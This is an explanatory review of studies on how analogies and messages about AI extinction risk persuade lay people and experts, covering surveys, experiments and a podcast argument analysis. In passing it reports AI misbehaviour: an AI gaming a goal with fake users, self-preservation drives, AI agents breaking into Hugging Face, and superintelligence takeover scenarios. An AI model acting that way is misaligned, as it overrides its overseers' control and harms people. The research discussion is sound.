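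Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who learned a lot that evening might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are. Of the ten self-described experts, only two moved down and none moved up, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

Soares gave the talk being studied, and Kestin ran the conversation. Their involvement is no reason to suspect the numbers, which come from simple counts, but it does affect the interpretation. People became more confident in their answers, especially those who had known little, and those who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. That explanation fits, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern.

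They also did not measure which analogies had an effect. The Tech's report on the talk, *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), contains no gorillas, ants, paperclips or visiting aliens. Soares began with mad scientists who breed incredibly intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. The analogy resembles Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dogs, since people do the breeding, but it is meant to alarm. Soares used it to explain that developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings.

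In another example, close to the paperclip story, an AI that has to keep a social media platform's users happy might find fake users easier to please, and "eat the Sun" for the energy to make more of them. Soares also compared AI's goals to human sexual desire, which evolved because it led to children and which people now satisfy while using birth control. Any of these examples, or Soares's answers to Kestin, could have changed someone's mind.

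### The essay experiment of 2016

Ten years earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander ran an experiment that did have a control group. According to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, about 3,000 of the blog's readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about the dangers of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read.

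Readers' concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who read about AI ended up more concerned than those who read the placebo. The four AI essays didn't differ clearly in their effects. Answers to more specific questions also moved slightly. For example, the average rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and the rating for how likely a hostile one was to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1.

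About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. This is the most useful result of the experiment, because the other studies here don't follow people for that long. Dropout makes it less certain, since only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey returned for the second. People who found the subject tiresome may have been less likely to return.

As a commenter objected, readers could also tell whether their essay was about AI risk, and some may have been agreeing with Alexander out of courtesy. The readers were unusual, too, in that only about 2% had never heard of the debate about AI risk. The 38% who knew only a little about it moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly more than everyone else, so this much larger study doesn't confirm that newcomers are especially easy to persuade.

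One of the four essays, by Lyle Cantor, told the paperclip story and then addressed readers who think the machine would realise that paperclips are a stupid goal. A commenter wrote that she stopped reading there. She had grown up on science fiction, had never supposed that an AI would think like a person, and felt patronised. Cantor replied that he had expected most readers to believe an AI couldn't have such a goal, and that this belief was the main obstacle to persuading people.

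They could both be right, because the paperclip story addresses a particular mistake and does little for people who haven't made it. If a story helps some people and irritates others, an average over the whole audience may hide both effects.

### What makes people want action

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

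Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The higher score for messages about weapons of mass destruction fits the AI Impacts result that people respond more to dangerous uses of AI than to AI taking over.

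The method forces people to choose, which helps when they would otherwise rate everything highly. But it can only rank messages, so a message could come last and still make many people want a new law. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, greatly lowered the average for mental health. Better wording might have raised the score for existential risk too.

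More importantly, participants only chose what they found compelling, and nobody signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret the choices as showing what would mobilise people, but their own focus groups give reason to doubt this. People there cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

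Trippenbach and colleagues want to build public pressure for AI regulation, and some of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on it. They had also argued on psychological grounds that warnings of extinction don't work, so the result supported a strategy they already favoured. But they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them. They weren't trying to show that the danger is unreal, and their result isn't evidence either way.

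Campaigners may not have to choose between the themes. In July and August 2026 the messaging firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that a case for safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but with this order listeners hear about real events before they have to imagine future ones.

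### Do extinction stories distract people?

Some critics think stories about extinction do harm even if they persuade, because they distract people from current problems, such as AI spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

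The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi give no result.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not clear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (not clear) | +0.07 (not clear) |
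| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not clear) |

People who read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause it. Reading can evidently change some views in one sitting, as it did when Hou and colleagues gave people alarming articles. But most of the results for immediate harms show either more concern or no clear change. The exception is the second experiment, in which people thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

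This is good evidence against the idea that a few headlines about extinction make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about whether such headlines distract from those problems in politics. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Extinction stories could displace other subjects there without changing what any reader thinks. We would need to study agendas and budgets to find out.

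### Who reasons better afterwards?

None of these researchers tested whether people reasoned better about AI. Grace and Young did ask participants whether they understood the argument, but people can easily be wrong about that.

Their music argument comes closest to such a test, although they didn't intend it as one. Someone who judged it as a reason to think that AI threatens humanity should have given it the lowest rating, but its average was between 2 and 3, like every other argument in the poll. Perhaps people were rating whether the claim about music was believable, which it was. In that case, calling an argument "compelling" may just mean agreeing with its contents, and a high rating for the gorilla comparison might mean only that people believe humans control what happens to gorillas.

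Campaigners can also raise concern in ways that have little to do with the quality of an argument. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger from AI, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. All the stories increased concern, but those about one identifiable victim increased it more than those that gave statistics. The most compelling story, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only one that hadn't come from the news.

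The researchers recommend analogies that are easy to imagine, such as a "population" of billions of AIs. They may be right, but their study compared victims with statistics and didn't test any analogies. They also say they aren't judging whether more concern would be good. A commenter pointed out that it is reasonable to measure concern only if people have also understood something true.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether people understand the gorilla comparison. After presenting it, they could ask which weakens the comparison more, the fact that gorillas are stronger than humans or the fact that gorillas never trained and tested humans. People who choose the second have learned what the argument depends on, whether or not they are any more worried.

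### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to the ant, gorilla, paperclip, alien and tool comparisons. People in the AI Impacts poll read different arguments, but only the "second species" argument was close to the gorilla comparison. The "catastrophic tools" argument used the idea of a tool to argue that AI is dangerous, which is the opposite of its usual purpose.

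*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested experts rather than a lay audience. It surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, and randomly gave each of them one of four passages to read. The passages included one by Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. With fewer than 30 readers per passage, the survey could reliably detect only a large effect. The passages also differed in author, subject and style, as well as in their arguments.

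An experiment could give each of the five analogies to a separate group and the same warning in plain words to a sixth. It would need about 3,900 participants to detect an effect as small as that of the crime metaphors. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment alone.

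## Surveys and recorded debates: the pictures the public and experts hold

Researchers can find out how people already picture AI by asking them, without running an experiment. Many experts have also explained their views for hours at a time on podcasts, which gives researchers a record of their arguments.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to finish the sentence "AI is like …" and give a reason. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month online, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They told participants they were interested in how people thought about AI, not in whether the answers were accurate. To keep out answers written by chatbots, they disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 metaphors that closely resembled ones from ChatGPT, which left 11,790.

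Software then turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted metaphors with similar numbers into 50 groups. The researchers merged these by hand into 20. For example, they put chefs who combine ingredients and people who string ideas together under "synthesizer". About 90% of the metaphors fitted one of the 20 groups.

| Change over the period | Metaphors and their share of the total |
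|---|---|
| More common | Assistant (8%), robot (8%), library (5%), mirror (4%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), god (1%) |
| Less common | Search engine (9%), computer (7%), synthesizer (3%) |
| No clear change | Brain (10%), force that will shape the future (5%), genie (4%), lifeform (2%), animal (2%), unexplored realm (2%), character from folklore (1%), thief (0.5%) |
| Uncertain | Tool (10%) |

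"Tool" came first, just ahead of "brain". It covers calculators, car engines and Swiss Army knives. Its trend is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between its frequency and time but label it not statistically significant. With 12 months of data, a correlation that high would be very significant, so either the figure or the label must be a misprint.

Tools account for 10% of the metaphors, but computers, search engines and libraries are also things people use. Counting all four, nearly a third of the metaphors present AI as something to use.

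None of the 20 groups is about ants, gorillas, paperclips or visiting aliens. The groups closest to the idea of a second species are lifeforms and animals, at 2% each, and in these the AI is usually the animal, as in Maas's list. One person compared AI to a dog learning tricks and another to a tame wolf that might be dangerous. But the question was about how AI works, and most people would take that to mean the AI they know. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a calculator could still think of superhuman AI as a rival species.

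The researchers describe their sample as nationally representative, which is doubtful. From May 2023 to April 2024, people aged 65 or over made up at most 3% of participants in any month, although they are more than a fifth of American adults.

### Friendlier and more human

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for how human, warm and competent it made AI sound. To measure human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, they compared each metaphor with long lists of words that people associate with those qualities or their opposites.

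The scores are rough. One person compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite, and this counted as warm.

Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. The researchers questioned different people each month, so they can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. The share of white participants also fell from 74% in May 2023 to 61% in April 2024. People of colour tended to give warmer and more human-like metaphors, so some of the increase may come from this change in the sample.

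The researchers then tested how well the metaphors predicted trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Trust included believing that AI will be accurate and safe, and willingness to adopt it included relying on its decisions or sharing personal information with it. Demographics, the month and how often people used AI explained about 12% of the variation in trust. The choice of metaphor added 3 percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6, for a total of 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the choice of metaphor added 2 points and the scores added 5, for a total of 18%.

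Cheng and colleagues write that metaphors and perceptions "strongly predict" both attitudes, but the totals they cite also include variation explained by demographics and AI use. The metaphor itself adds little, and about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained.

People who called AI a god or a brain trusted it more, while those who called it a thief trusted it less, which is unsurprising because the word already expresses distrust. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show causation, but they suggest that people might trust AI more appropriately if they thought of it as a tool instead of a genie or a god. This may be sensible advice about today's chatbots, but it assumes that a new metaphor would change people's trust. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording made little difference to what people thought of AI.

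### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Experts might have more settled pictures of AI than the public because they have thought about it for longer. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI before giving them a passage to read. The survey concerned AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superhuman AI.

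The table shows how many experts agreed with five of the statements before the reading, and each group's average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
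| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and those who agreed with one of the last two tended to agree with the other. Field concludes that experts have two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent.

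That conclusion is too strong, because Field looked at which answers went together and did not sort the experts into groups. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between two extremes. Many experts also mixed the two views. 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, because a danger can be overstated and still deserve attention.

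Field also writes that people with the agent view see future AIs as more like species than tools. But none of the nine statements mentions species, so we don't know how many experts would accept that comparison.

### Does reading about AI safety change the picture?

The experts who knew AI safety terminology were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

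Field takes this to suggest that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. The gap between 29% and 41% also amounts to just two or three people, because only about a fifth of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

Field misreports that fifth in the abstract, writing that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. The remaining 37%, which includes the 21%, knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

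Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. Experts who care about AI safety or those with strong objections may have been more likely to reply, and either could make a large difference to the results. If 37% of those who replied think future AIs will be tools, but 60% of those who didn't reply think so, the figure for everyone invited is about 58%.

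The safety researchers were recruited differently. Most were on the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and where Field was a fellow, so their views are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general think. There were also very few of them, probably seven, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths. They are likely both to know the terminology and to worry about AI, so they may account for part of the link between the two.

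Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read. The experts were slightly more concerned about AI afterward, but the increase was too small to show that the passages had any effect. They found Russell's passage the most convincing.

The survey can't confirm Field's suggestion that the experts resisted changing their minds because their world views were robust. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so a comparison of two passages would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. To produce a difference that large, many experts would have had to move from "neutral" to "agree".

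### Interviews with 97 researchers

To get the nine statements, Field used a language model to pick out the main objections in 42 of the transcripts from interviews by Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford. Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to major conferences. Gates explained why it might be hard to make an AI pursue the intended goals and why an AI might have incentives to keep itself running, then asked whether the arguments seemed valid.

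When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. So a conversation may change beliefs even when a short passage does not. But Gates had no control group, and people can easily be wrong about what changed their minds. Most of the researchers Gates invited never replied, and those who did were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. We also can't tell from the interviews whether any particular analogy made a difference, because Gates didn't vary the analogies between interviewees.

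### Taking arguments apart

Surveys show which statements people agree with, but not how they reason from one to another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to reconstruct that reasoning from 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, dating from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews scientists, company founders and others, often for two or three hours.

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

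This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except pairs from the same person. Of these 9,182 pairs, 82% were disagreements, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. Finally, the models looked for the premises on which each pair clashed, and called a clash a root if settling another clash would not make it disappear.

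| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in these arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern causes or forecasts. The guests mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible. They often mentioned present facts, but disagreed about them less than that would suggest. Each of the AI analogies is meant to support a claim about causes or the future, such as that a more intelligent party ends up in control.

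### Turbojets and perpetual motion

Experts have their own analogies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told Fridman that AI will become safe the way jet engines did. Engineers improved the designs over decades without starting from a general principle of turbojet safety, and the improvements also made the engines safer. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while the system kept changing itself.

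Koçak and colleagues classify this clash of analogies as secondary. In their analysis, it follows from a disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about that, they would no longer disagree about which analogy fits.

The analogies would then express the forecast rather than support it. But the classification is debatable, because even if AI improves slowly, Yampolskiy could still argue that nobody can keep software free of bugs for a century. The models' classification also covers only how the arguments fit together, not how the two men came to believe them. LeCun, for example, may expect gradual progress partly because jet engines developed gradually.

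The investor Marc Andreessen argues that the usual warnings, which resemble the paperclip story, contradict themselves because they describe an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but follows rules blindly. His objection is fair when the imagined machine takes a careless order literally, but not when it has a goal that nobody chose.

### Aliens, successors and tools on the podcast

Koçak and colleagues also grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story. Three of the groups resemble the analogies in the public debate.

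| Picture of AI | Side | Arguments | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that people direct | Optimistic | 8 | 8 |
| A successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| Alien minds | Pessimistic | 5 | 4 |

The argument from alien minds goes as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI need not be conscious, have a body or think like a human.
2. Its goals and methods may be beyond what people can imagine.
3. People will therefore fail to recognise it, predict it or communicate with it.
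4. This allows it to dominate or harm humanity.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because strangeness alone gives an AI neither the power nor a reason to harm anyone.

Unlike the gorilla argument, the successor argument emphasises that people will have nothing necessary left to contribute once AI matches them in most kinds of work, so AI will take over the leading role. This is closer to what happened to horses than to what happened to gorillas.

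The tool argument is that AI systems have no will of their own and do what people direct them to do, so any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. The conclusion follows, but people who worry about AI agents reject the premise, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. It counts as optimistic here because on this view AI itself is not the threat, although these speakers also warned about surveillance, manipulation and weapons.

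All three groups are small. The most common pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals pushes humanity aside, appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. The most common optimistic story, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, appears in 10 arguments by 10 speakers.

These counts probably understate how often guests use analogies. The models summarised each conversation before extracting the arguments, and the researchers then grouped the arguments by cause and effect. If a guest mentioned gorillas to illustrate a point about intelligence and power, the argument could easily end up in a group that doesn't mention gorillas.

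Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They checked the arguments against the summaries, so they couldn't have noticed an analogy that the summaries left out. The later steps are less certain. When the models were used to identify the exact premises on which two guests disagreed, the answers from the first two models each matched the final answer only about 60% of the time.

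### Months of discussion

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) describes a project in which people with opposing views answered one another for months, which Fridman's guests mostly did not do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger from AI in this century. In an adversarial collaboration like this one, opponents try to find out together where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

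The two sides ended up little closer than they began. Koçak and colleagues point out that the project also traced the disagreement to forecasts, beliefs about causes, and different ideas of intelligence and control, not to moral values. This finding is more credible because the two studies reached it using very different methods. In a separate forecasting tournament, four months of discussion also did little to change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

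One interview with Gates had a lasting effect on half of the researchers, while the institute's months of discussion achieved little. This may be because the participants differed. The institute chose people because they disagreed about AI risk, and they already had firm opinions on it, whereas many of Gates's researchers may have been thinking seriously about the arguments for the first time. The two studies also measured different things. Someone can truthfully report that an interview affected their beliefs without having changed their estimate of the danger.

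### Do analogies move experts?

One expert might hear AI called a tool and conclude that people will always be able to switch it off. Another might believe that for technical reasons and call AI a tool as shorthand. A third might have come to both views through years of building software that acted only on command. All three would give the same two answers in Field's survey, so the correlation would be the same in each case, even though the analogy changed only the first expert's mind.

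The podcast doesn't separate these cases either, because guests explain opinions they already hold. Opponents in the adversarial collaboration exchanged whatever arguments they liked, and Field's passages differed in many ways, so nobody can isolate the effect of an analogy in either.

The limited evidence suggests that a new analogy seldom changes the mind of an expert with a firm view. None of the ten self-described experts at Soares's Harvard talk became more worried, and months of argument barely changed the views of the institute's participants. But an analogy may have influenced these people much earlier. A student who went into AI safety because they read about paperclips in 2014 would be surveyed as an expert today, and would probably have better reasons by now.
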